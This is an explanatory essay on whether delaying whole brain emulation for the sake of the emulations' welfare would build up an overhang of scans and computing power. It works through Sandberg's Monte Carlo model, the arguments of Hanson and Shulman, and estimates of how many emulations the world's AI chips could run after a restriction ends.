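# Would delaying brain emulation on welfare grounds create an overhang of scans and computing power?

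## What brain emulation needs and what an overhang is

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular brain in a computer. The resulting program, also called an emulation, would model the brain's cells and connections closely enough to behave as that brain would. After a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote a technical roadmap, *Whole brain emulation*, and judged that the technology looked achievable by extending existing technologies.

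If an emulation works as a brain does, it might also be able to suffer as a brain does, so some people think nobody should start one until researchers know much more about what it would experience. One reply is that waiting has its own risk. Microscopes and computers would keep improving, and when the wait ended, people could start a very large number of emulations at once. That might go worse for both the emulations and humans than a slow start. The unused capacity that builds up during the wait is called an overhang.

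### A scan, a brain model and a computer

A scan is the stored record of one brain's structure, meaning its neurons and the synapses through which they pass signals. With present methods, making a synapse-level scan destroys the brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the usual procedure. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from section to section, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome. It is incomplete because electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry, which helps determine how strongly one neuron drives the next. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until light microscopes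 can pick out synapses, and keeps molecular labels intact.

A brain model is the set of rules for how neurons and synapses behave and change. A programmer cannot tell from a connectome alone when a neuron will fire, or how an hour of activity will strengthen or weaken its synapses. Researchers try to find these rules by recording living neurons and adjusting a model's parameters until it fires as the real cells did. Some models treat a neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, while others track the ion channels in its membrane. Nobody yet knows how much of this detail a faithful emulation requires. Much of a brain model would presumably carry over from one mouse to the next, whereas a scan describes only one individual.

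Emulation also needs a computer that can update every neuron and synapse in small steps of simulated time. For mammal brains, Zanichelli and colleagues find that processing speed is less of an obstacle than memory and the rate at which chips can exchange data. Schons, the leader of that project, estimates in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that simulating a human brain with very simple model neurons would take about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train and run AI systems.

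Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write just as the diarist did, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it had none. The difference is hard to detect from behaviour alone. In *The digital sphinx*, for example, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used a model of a worm's wiring to make a simulated fly's body walk quite realistically.

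### From worm to human

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring in 1986 and have since mapped nine more worms, yet no good emulation of the worm exists. This is partly because the best recordings, according to Schons, cover only about half of its neurons, and only for a few minutes. In *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the McGovern Institute's interviews with brain researchers at MIT, doctoral student Davy Deng concludes that wiring alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain.

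In September 2026, a team led by the Janelia Research Campus published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. The map, which anyone can download, contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. Fly models so far reproduce a few behaviours, and people in the field disagree about how to interpret them. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg 2026) that a fly's connectome was controlling a simulated body. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* replied that routines already present in the simulated body produced the walking and grooming.

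A mouse has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is one cubic millimetre, mostly visual cortex. Princeton University (2025) reported more than half a billion connections in it. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* puts the whole brain at about 500 times that size. Schons sees a path to a full map in about five years, while the McGovern Institute reports that researchers estimate another 10 to 15. The estimates may differ because of funding, since Schons is describing what a well-funded project could do with the newest methods.

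The human brain has 86 billion neurons, and mapping them has barely begun. The largest human sample mapped at synapse level is about a cubic millimetre, and by the time of the 2025 report proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Computing has gone further. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120th of natural speed. The group had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the model matched the human brain's neuron count but did not reproduce its actual wiring.

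Schons's optimistic guess for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, but he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, also thinks it is probably a few decades away. Schons expects AI to speed up parts of the work enormously, but doubts that the whole pipeline will speed up as much, because so much of it involves handling biological tissue. He also expects the first models to pool data from many people, so they would emulate a generic human brain rather than any particular person's. A shorter initiative at Stanford plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports open questions about its feasibility and usefulness. A model trained this way might match a brain's outputs without reproducing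 the processes that produce them.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the research that Schons led, identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms. If that stays true, a great deal of computing power will already exist when somebody first has a usable scan and a brain model to go with it.

### Why the run matters, and why copies are cheap

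Running an emulation means executing it on a computer, as opposed to storing its data on a disk. The welfare concern is about running it. Pain takes time, and in a living brain it accompanies neurons firing and changing one another's state. Nothing fires or changes in a stored scan, so there is no process that could be an experience. A scan can still raise questions of privacy and consent, especially if it comes from a person.

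A computer running an emulation goes through something like the brain's own sequence of causes and effects. Whether that is enough for feeling is an open question, and the McGovern researchers disagree about it. Catherine Liang thinks emulation may become a reality if consciousness depends mainly on the brain's functional organisation, meaning how its parts affect one another. Alan Jasanoff doubts that a map of all the neurons and their interactions would explain why anything feels like something, but asks how a conscious emulation could escape virtual equivalents of suffering. Caitlin Lienkaemper grants that a very detailed simulation could in theory be conscious, but points out that no existing theory gives reason to trust any measurement of its consciousness. This makes policy difficult, because an operator could run an emulation for a year and have no agreed way to find out whether it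 had suffered.

That is the case for a run restriction, meaning a law, norm or funding rule that holds back runs for the sake of the emulations' welfare while other research continues. Developers can also take precautions voluntarily. Andregg wrote that nobody knows what Eon's fly model experiences and that the company was working to give it a rich environment. The overhang argument concerns what a run restriction would do if a government or funder imposed one, whatever rules are in force now.

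The argument has force because emulations are easy to copy. The first emulation of a brain requires a scan and a brain model, and Schons puts the initial cost for a human in the tens of billions of dollars. To make a second emulation of the same brain, the operator copies the files and runs them on other machines, paying only for hardware and electricity. Sandberg and Bostrom expected copyable brains to have a substantial economic impact. A human population takes decades to raise a new generation of adults, but every copy of an adult emulation would start as an adult, so a population of emulations could grow as fast as people assigned computers to it.

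### Compute overhang and scan overhang

AI forecasters have used a similar idea for some time. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* applies the term to a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software is developed, so many such systems will probably be running very soon after the first.

The compute overhang for emulations is the computing power available when people first run one, minus what that one emulation needs. Suppose a mouse emulation needs 20 GPUs, which is Schons's figure if it uses the simplest kind of model neuron, and the laboratories able to run it own 1,000 in total. The first emulation would use 20, leaving an overhang of 980, enough to start 49 more immediately. If the laboratories owned only 20 GPUs, there would be no overhang. AI Impacts also describes this opposite case, in which the software is ready while hardware is still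 expensive, and the new systems stay rare for a while.

A scan overhang is a stock of usable scans that accumulates before anyone is allowed or able to run them. If a laboratory scans five mouse brains a year during a ten-year restriction, it will have scans of fifty different mice ready to run when the restriction ends. Ten worm connectomes already exist, the first of them forty years old, but if Deng is right that they lack necessary information, no brain model will ever be able to emulate a worm from them, and they should not count.

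Computing power limits how many emulations can run at once, and scans limit how many different individuals can be emulated. With one scan and a large compute overhang, an operator could start thousands of copies of one mouse. With fifty scans and 20 GPUs, the operator could run the fifty mice only one at a time.

Computing power grows with or without a restriction, and this growth is not the same thing as either overhang. Suppose computing power doubles every year, and there is just enough for one emulation in the year emulation becomes possible. If runs begin at once, the number running each year can be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. If a restriction holds for the first five years, the number can be 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 32. By the sixth year both worlds have the same computers and can have the same number of emulations, but people in the first world have had five years of small populations in which to notice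 mistakes and change their practice. The objection to the restriction therefore has to be about the sudden jump from 0 to 32, not just the large number of emulations afterwards, which ordinary growth would have led to anyway.

Only the binding delay adds to the jump. This is the time between the arrival of the last technology that emulation needs and the end of the restriction. A ban from 2030 to 2045 would add one year's build-up if the last technology arrived in 2044, and none if it arrived in 2046. An overhang may also form without a restriction, if computers are plentiful before anyone has a good scan or brain model, so a restriction is responsible only for what it adds to the overhang.

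### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A run restriction holds back emulation runs that would otherwise take place.
2. Scanning and computer hardware go on advancing regardless.
3. The restriction later ends.
4. People then use the accumulated capacity quickly, and start many emulations within a short time.
5. Such a rapid start is worse for the emulations' welfare, and for human safety, than a gradual one.

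Therefore the restriction leads to a worse start than emulation would have had without it.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Laboratories might ignore the restriction or move to a country without one, so runs would continue and the overhang would be much smaller. Scanning might stall because funders lose interest in brains that nobody is allowed to run, even while demand from AI companies keeps chips improving. A legislature might never lift the restriction. If it did, the chips might be used for more profitable work instead of emulations. A rapid start might do no extra harm if researchers had used the delay to learn how to recognise distress in an emulation. Either harm in the last premise can also occur without the other, because a large population of contented emulations might still be dangerous to humans, and a miserable one might threaten nobody.

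Even if all five premises are true, they show only that the delay does some harm. To show that the restriction is a mistake, a critic has to compare this harm with the suffering that the restriction prevented while it lasted. In the doubling example, a five-year delay prevents 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 emulation-years, and the critic would have to show that the sudden arrival of 32 emulations does more harm than those 31 years would have done.

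## Why the last missing technology decides how sudden emulation would be

The doubling example began with computers that could run exactly one emulation in the year emulation became possible. That would be true only if computing power were the last technology to arrive. If scans or brain models took longer, computers would have kept improving in the meantime, and thousands of emulations might start in the first year even without a restriction. How much a restriction adds to the overhang therefore depends on which technology arrives last.

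### Early arguments for hurrying

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) argued that political delay would make emulation more sudden. He supposed that AI would prove very hard to design, and that computers would match the power of the human brain well before anybody could model how the brain's small parts behave. Voters might then want to forbid "uploads", his word for emulations. Without a world government, though, some country would eventually develop them, and because computers would have kept improving, copies would be cheaper and faster by then. Billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job before anyone else had a chance. The change would also happen faster, with more risk of military and social instability.

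In a footnote, Hanson took the opposite view of nanotechnology assemblers, machines that would build things atom by atom. Ordinary manufacturing would improve while people waited, so assemblers would be less of a jump, unless engineers used the wait to design things for them to build. Delay therefore makes a technology's arrival more sudden if the things it needs improve in the meantime, and less sudden if the things it would replace improve. Emulation needs computers, but emulations would also have competitors. Hanson assumed that human thinking would still be scarce and valuable when uploads arrived, and the economic shock would be smaller if AI systems were already doing much of that work.

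Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, explained why the amount of available hardware would matter so much. Suppose emulated engineers take over the work of improving emulation software. The research they do each year depends on how much hardware they have and how many engineers each unit of it can run. That second number rises as research accumulates, because better software lets the same chips run more engineers. If there is little hardware, the easy improvements may run out before they have added many engineers, and progress slows. With ten times as much hardware, each improvement adds ten times as many engineers. Shulman thought that a government could have millions of copies running immediately if it gave a project much of the country's server capacity. Hanson replied that a firm with cheap emulations would make profits but would have no special advantage in finding cheaper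 ones, since anybody with money can pay for research. They disagreed about whether one project would pull ahead of the others, but many copies could run at once on either view.

Two years later, Shulman and Anders Sandberg made this point about AI in general in a Munich talk, published as *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg 2010). They were responding to forecasters who expected cheap computers to bring human-level AI within a few decades. Sandberg summarised the talk in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010). If hardware is the limit, the first human-level system will need about the largest computer that researchers can afford, leaving little computing power for a second. The number of systems can then grow only as fast as hardware does. If software is the limit, computers will have been powerful enough for years, so many copies,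 or very fast ones, can start at once. Anyone who expects AI to arrive late because the software is hard should therefore also expect it to arrive suddenly. Sandberg thought it difficult to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and gradual.

He also thought that if emulation came first, while computers were still expensive, society might get a gradual transition instead of a sharp one, and that more work on scanning and neuroscience would speed up emulation. But he warned that researchers might get stuck on the neuroscience, and that "hardware overhang applies to brain emulations too."

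In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that emulation would generally be safer if it happened sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. They added, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before scientists fully understand them, and they linked much of the remaining risk to computer security.

Hanson and Sandberg both concluded that researchers should hurry. But a restriction on running emulations, unlike slow research, delays only the final step, so their reasoning applies to it only if everything else is ready.

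### Which technology would come last

Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that emulation was most likely to be held back by the computing power needed to run in real time and the money needed for large automated scanning facilities. How much computing power an emulation needs depends on how finely it has to model the brain. For each level of detail, their roadmap estimates the computing power required and the year in which a million dollars would buy enough for a human brain if the trends of 2008 continued.

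| What the emulation models | Operations per second | Year, on supercomputer price trends | Year, on ordinary computer trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons as simple units that fire | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Amounts of each protein | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The earliest of these dates has already proved too optimistic. Schons estimates that emulating a human brain with very simple neurons would take 20,000 GPUs, and nobody can buy GPUs at $50 each. The biological question is also no closer to being answered. Zanichelli and colleagues still call hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and quote estimates from the roadmap that range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. That range excludes the roadmap's figure for single molecules.

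As Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out, a mass market drives chips forward whether or not anyone cares about emulation, while microscopy and computational neuroscience depend on research grants and niche customers. Late funding would also help some technologies more than others, because an investor can more easily pay for extra microscopes or a bigger computer than for an understanding of how neurons work. Neuroscience is therefore the part most likely to stall for decades while computers keep improving.

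The more recent view that experimental data are the main barrier fits Hanson's 1994 assumption that hardware would be ready before brain models. But computing is not plentiful yet. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents (an H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip), which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. If we had a complete human scan and brain model tomorrow, a million dollars would run one emulation for between 12 and 50 hours. Any overhang would have to build up over the decades of biological research still needed.

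### Sandberg's model of 2014

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put probabilities on all this. The Monte Carlo method deals with uncertain inputs by drawing them at random, working out the result and repeating the process many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios in roughly these steps:

1. Draw a level of detail, centred on the electrical behaviour of parts of neurons, and work out from it how much computing power one emulation needs.
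2. Draw a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with a budget in the low millions as likely as one in the hundreds of millions.
3. Draw a future for the price of computing. Sandberg resampled historical data at random and fitted an S-shaped curve to each sample, so that computing power per dollar climbs steeply and eventually levels off. The hardware date is the year in which the budget first buys enough.
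4. Draw a year within the next 30 for the start of serious research on scanning whole brains. Scanning succeeds about ten years after that, with a standard deviation of ten years. Sandberg regarded this as an engineering job comparable to the Human Genome Project.
5. Draw a neuroscience date, when researchers can turn a scan into a working model. It counts from the same starting year but has a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg saw no good way to predict progress on such an open-ended problem.

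Emulation becomes possible on the latest of the three dates:

*T*(ready) = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience))

In 20% of the scenarios, computers never became good enough. In the rest, the median arrival date for emulation was 2064, with a quarter before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These figures assume that emulation is feasible, since Sandberg did not estimate the chance that brains cannot be computed or that scans miss something essential.

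### Overshoot and warning time

Sandberg then measured the overhang in each scenario by its "overshoot", the number of emulations that one million dollars can run when emulation first becomes possible. He chose a million dollars because an emulation at about that price would begin to compete economically with a human.

If hardware is last, overshoot in the model always lies between 0.001 and 1, because on the hardware date the project's entire budget buys just enough computing for one emulation. If the budget was $1 billion, a million dollars would buy a thousandth of an emulation, and if it was $1 million, the same money would buy exactly one. After that, a million dollars buys more only as computing gets cheaper. In the 2008 roadmap, processing power per dollar improves tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on the type of computer. At those rates, the price of an emulation would take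 11 to 19 years to fall from a billion dollars to a million, which would give people a long time to get used to emulations and find out what is wrong with them.

If scanning or neuroscience is last, computing has been getting cheaper ever since the hardware date, and overshoot has no such ceiling. It was below 1,000 in the densest half of the scenarios, but reached several billion in the top quarter and 10¹⁶ in the top tenth. These extremes come from scenarios in which brains turn out to be simpler than expected and scientists discover this only after computers have improved enormously. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them. A figure like 10¹⁶ is weak support for any conclusion, because it mostly reflects extrapolating a fitted curve many decades beyond its data.

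An operator could use the same surplus to run fewer emulations much faster than real time, up to the limit of how well the work divides among processors. Running an emulation at a tenth of natural speed needs only a tenth of the computing power, so a project that accepted that speed could start earlier, which would make a hardware-limited arrival more gradual. The need for electricity might make it more gradual still. Sandberg left energy prices out of the model, but in most of his scenarios the first emulation used far more power than a living brain, and in some it used more than the world's total electricity production.

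How much warning people get also depends on which technology comes last. If hardware is last, smaller animals would be emulated before humans because their brains need less computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a mouse emulation would be affordable 11 to 19 years before a human one, and a macaque emulation three to five years before, assuming that computing needs scale with the number of synapses. If neuroscience is last, the breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps long after most people had stopped paying attention to the field. If scanning is last, operators might have enough computers for a large population but only a few brains to copy, much like the few dozen uploads in Hanson's essay.

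The effects of emulation could be somewhat sudden even if hardware is the last technology to arrive. In a later post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson calls emulation an all-or-nothing technology. He argues that emulations would substitute so closely for people, and could have such an advantage in hardware, that they should displace most human workers over a short period. If he is right, the labour market might change quickly once the price of running an emulation fell below human wages. That could still be many years after the first emulation is run, but a large overhang would remove this delay.

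Sandberg's results also complicate the idea that early arrivals are gradual and late ones sudden. In his scenarios, arrivals limited by neuroscience or scanning tended to come earlier than those limited by hardware, partly because he assumed that serious research would begin within 30 years. Many early arrivals were therefore sudden, and some of the latest were gradual because computers had only just become good enough. This is consistent with Eckersley and Sandberg's argument that, if an emulation needs a fixed amount of computing, an earlier arrival is more gradual because fewer copies could run at the start in 2050 than in 2070. But if emulation does arrive in 2070, each emulation may need a million times more computing. How sudden an arrival will be therefore depends on how long the hardware has been good enough before the first emulation runs, which we can't tell from the calendar year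 alone.

### The cost floor and the later versions

An S-shaped curve implies that computing eventually stops getting cheaper. Hanson objected when Sandberg published an early version of the model, in which costs came close to their floor by about 2040. If they stayed there, growing brains in wombs might remain cheaper for ages than computing them in factories, which Hanson found wildly implausible. He accepted that physical limits exist and that progress could slow, but he saw no reason for costs to stop falling so soon, so far above the cost of biological brains. He also complained that the money available for an emulation project never grew in the model, as though economic growth were about to end.

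Version 1.2, the source of the 2064 median, uses different historical data. Sandberg also tried a plain exponential curve, which has no floor. The project budgets did not change.

| Data and curve | Median arrival | Hardware last | Neuroscience last | Scanning last | Computers never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early versions: Nordhaus data, S-curve | 2059 | 32% | 51% | 17% | 51% |
| Version 1.2: Koh and Magee data, S-curve | 2064 | 56% | 35% | 8% | 20% |
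| Exponential curve | 2115 | Generally | Rarely | Rarely | None |

Removing the floor made emulation arrive much later, contrary to what Hanson's objection might suggest, because a single exponential follows the slow average of the whole historical record and misses the faster progress after 2000. Overshoots in that run were generally mild because computers were nearly always the last technology to arrive. A steeper exponential would do the reverse, making scanning or neuroscience last more often.

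Sandberg judged that these alternatives did not drastically change his conclusions. That seems right about whether a very sudden arrival is possible. It is much less convincing about how likely one is, because using a different record of past computer prices was enough to change the usual bottleneck from neuroscience to hardware.

The model's numbers are now best treated as historical. Sandberg described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, to be taken "with a great deal of salt", and it predates the enormous recent spending on AI chips. Its 2064 median still appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which mistakenly credits it to the 2008 roadmap. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* reports expert estimates of the mid-2040s at the earliest, not counting any help from artificial general intelligence, and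 even these mostly refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds. Sandberg's rule that the latest date decides still holds, because it doesn't depend on any of his numbers.

### Permission as a fourth date

Sandberg's model contains no laws. The extension that follows is new and not his, and its dates are made up to show the mechanism. Let *T*(permission) be the date on which a run restriction ends. If everybody obeys it, runs start at

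*T*(start) = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience), *T*(permission))

The binding delay is *T*(start) minus *T*(ready), which is zero if permission comes before the technology is ready.

Suppose hardware first becomes good enough in 2050, when one emulation costs $100 million, and that the price then falls tenfold every 6.4 years, the slower of the roadmap's rates.

| Scan and brain model ready | Restriction ends | First runs | Binding delay | Emulations per $1 million at the start |
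|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | No restriction | 2050 | 0 years | 0.01 |
| 2045 | 2048 | 2050 | 0 years | 0.01 |
| 2045 | 2065 | 2065 | 15 years | 2.2 |
| 2060 | No restriction | 2060 | 0 years | 0.37 |
| 2060 | 2065 | 2065 | 5 years | 2.2 |

If the biology is ready in 2045 and there is no restriction, emulation arrives gradually. An operator with $1 billion could start ten emulations in 2050 and would have to wait for prices to fall before starting many more. A restriction that ends in 2048 changes nothing, because nobody could have run an emulation before 2050. If the restriction lasts until 2065, emulation arrives suddenly, because permission rather than hardware is the last requirement to be met. The same operator could then start about 2,200 emulations at once with $1 billion.

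If the scan and brain model are not ready until 2060, a restriction lasting until 2065 also ends with 2,200 emulations for $1 billion. But most of that overhang would have existed without the restriction. Computing became about 37 times cheaper before the scan and brain model were ready, and only about six times cheaper during the five years when the restriction was what prevented emulation. Blaming the restriction for the entire overhang would overstate its effect by a factor of 37.

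These multipliers depend heavily on how fast computing improves. Fifteen years of binding delay makes emulation about 220 times cheaper at the slower rate and about 11,000 times cheaper at the faster one. Once prices stop falling, further delay adds nothing to overshoot. If Hanson's doubts about the cost floor are right and costs keep falling, long restrictions will build up a larger overhang than Sandberg's S-curves suggest.

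A restriction would be less dangerous than a late breakthrough in neuroscience in one respect. People could prepare for the end of a ban because a legislature can announce the date years ahead, which nobody can do for a breakthrough. If the ban also covered animals, people would have less information to prepare with, because there would be no mouse emulations to learn from.

The formula also treats the four dates as independent, but they may not be. Researchers would struggle to test a brain model they weren't allowed to run, so a restriction could push back the neuroscience date. That would make the binding delay shorter than it looks, although emulation would still come later, when computers would be cheaper.

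A legislature would have to choose an end date for the ban without knowing when the technology will be ready. Sandberg's distribution is dated but gives a rough sense of the odds. Among scenarios in which emulation ever becomes possible, a ban ending in 2040 would delay it in 2.4%, one ending in 2053 in a quarter, and one ending in 2064 in half. With the exponential curve, even a ban lasting until 2100 would delay it in fewer than a quarter.

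## How many emulations could start when a restriction ends

The number of emulations that a million dollars can run measures their price. The number that could start on the day a restriction ended would also depend on how many suitable chips already existed and how many each emulation needed.

### What one emulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated how much computation two kinds of human brain model would need. The simpler kind, in which neurons add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, takes between 4 and 40 operations per neuron for each simulated millisecond. The more detailed kind divides every neuron into five compartments and tracks the ion channels in each, which takes over 3,000 operations per millisecond. It also models how the supply of transmitter at synapses runs down with use and then recovers.

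Synapses account for nearly all the work, because a human brain has about 170 trillion of them, or 2,000 for every neuron. In the more detailed model, one update of one synapse takes about eight operations, and the computer updates every synapse once per 0.1 milliseconds:

170 trillion synapses × 8 operations × 10,000 updates per second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The neurons add only another 2%.

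The 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the AI transition, which gave the earlier figure of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, starts from this model. Its author made the estimates with help from the AI model Claude and calls them rough. An H100 can perform about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind that brain simulation uses, so the calculations alone would need about 209,000 chips. But a chip also has to fetch each synapse's state from memory before updating it, and fetching 170 trillion states 10,000 times a second takes longer than the calculations. One emulation run this way would need 400,000 to a million H100s.

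Most of those updates are unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire one to five times a second on average, and between spikes a synapse relaxes along a known curve. An event-driven simulation therefore updates each synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how it has changed since the last one. Each update takes about 100 operations instead of eight, but happens perhaps once a second instead of 10,000 times, so the work on synapses falls by a factor of about 800. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the total work to fall by several orders of magnitude, which looks too optimistic for the detailed model. Its neurons still need an update every 0.1 milliseconds, and those updates make up 2% of the original work, so the total can't fall by more than about fiftyfold. The memo assumes a saving of between 10 and 50 times.

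After this saving, memory is the limit. An idle synapse needs no calculation, but its state still has to stay in fast memory in case a spike arrives. The models in Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates leave out long-term changes in synapses, so an emulation built on them could not form new memories. The memo estimates that including those changes would bring the state of a whole brain to about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes. One H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The lower estimates assume that programmers can delete the weakest synapses without harming the emulation, which nobody has shown for a detailed brain model.

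| How the emulation runs | What limits it | H100-equivalents | Cost per hour at $2 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every synapse updated at every step | Fetching data from memory | 400,000 to 1,000,000 | $800,000 to $2,000,000 |
| Event-driven, all synapses kept | Size of memory | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Event-driven, some synapses deleted | Size of memory | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Event-driven, most synapses deleted | Size of memory | 10,000 | $20,000 |

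The middle figure of $40,000 an hour comes to about $350 million a year.

Some existing computers have enough memory for one or two human emulations. The American supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for one emulation that stores every synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the needs of a human emulation with Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s. Their comparison uses the cluster's peak speed on the matrix arithmetic of AI models, which a brain simulation can't exploit, but 100,000 H100s also have 8 petabytes of memory, enough for two emulations.

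These figures depend on five compartments per neuron being enough. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a faithful model might need hundreds, and both of their models omit the brain's non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. The computing power needed could also be much lower. In a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 15 H100s at the memo's rate, would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. But his estimate is for matching the brain's abilities with the best possible software, and an emulation also has to reproduce how a particular brain works.

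Extra chips would not make one emulation much faster. All the chips have to finish each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time and exchange spikes before any of them can begin the next. With 20,000 chips, each simulates 4.3 million neurons, and updating those takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, each step has to finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for communication. At ten times human speed, it has to finish in ten, which is less than the update alone takes. The memo therefore puts the maximum at about five times human speed. Spreading the neurons over more chips would raise the cost of each emulation, and at a hundred times human speed one message across the network would take up the whole step. An operator with a large surplus of chips would gain much more by running additional copies than by trying to speed up one emulation.

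Running emulations slowly also saves less hardware than it seems to. An emulation at a tenth of natural speed needs a tenth of the calculation but just as much memory, so it occupies nearly as many chips. An operator with room for 20 emulations could do better by keeping 200 on disk and running them in turns, each for a tenth of the time.

### The world's stock of chips

The memo takes its figures for the world's supply of AI chips from the forecast *AI 2027*: 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million a year later and 100 million at the end of 2027. The research group Epoch AI tracks the actual supply. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Probably only 12 to 16 million of those were running, because data centres take months to install new chips. Epoch AI expected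 the total to grow two- to threefold in 2026, so 40 million is a reasonable round figure for the end of 2026.

At 20,000 each, the whole 40 million could run 2,000 human emulations. One per cent of it could run 20.

If an emulation's chips exchange signals every 0.1 milliseconds, they also have to be at one site or at sites close together, because light travels only about 20 kilometres through optical fibre in that time. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By June 2025 it was 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 15 emulations. Few organisations own sites that large. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the capacity shipped since 2022 has gone to the United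 States. A restriction in the United States alone would cover most of the hardware, and when it ended, a few boards of directors could decide how many emulations to start.

### How a delay multiplies the number

Let *N*₀ be the number of emulations that the available chips could run on the day the last technology arrives. If capacity doubles every *d* years and the binding delay is *D* years, the number that can start when the restriction ends is

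*N*(*D*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*D*/*d*)

If everything except permission were ready at the end of 2026 and operators could use 1% of the world's 40 million H100-equivalents, *N*₀ would be 20. After a ten-year binding delay, 640 emulations could start if capacity doubled every two years (20 × 2⁵), or 20,480 if it doubled every year (20 × 2¹⁰). This example is not a forecast, since nobody has a human scan or brain model and the 1% is a guess.

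| Doubling time of capacity | No delay | Five-year binding delay | Ten-year binding delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 | 113 | 640 |
| 1 year | 20 | 640 | 20,480 |
| 7.6 months (the pace of 2025) | 20 | 4,860 | 1.2 million |

The result depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting number. If the real *N*₀ were 200, every entry would be ten times larger, but the error from a wrong doubling time grows with each year of delay. *N*₀ also depends on when emulation becomes possible. If that happened in 2046 and capacity had doubled every two years until then, 20,480 emulations could start at once with no restriction. A ten-year ban would raise that to about 655,000, which is still a factor of 32.

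The row with the fastest growth reflects recent experience. The world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how countries could verify promises to restrain AI development, assumes a doubling every six months. Growth already shows signs of slowing. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that quarterly additions to capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023.

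The growth rate of 2025 is a poor guide to a ten-year ban. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product, and the largest buyers have been raising their spending by about 70% a year. If total spending grew that fast for ten more years, it would reach roughly twice today's gross world product. Epoch AI thinks the growth can continue beyond the next few years only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. If annual spending stayed level, capacity would still grow because chips improve. Epoch AI says that a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, which would eventually give a doubling time of 2.6 years. The two-year row is therefore fairly close to what would happen if the boom levelled off, while the one-year row assumes that the boom continues for another decade.

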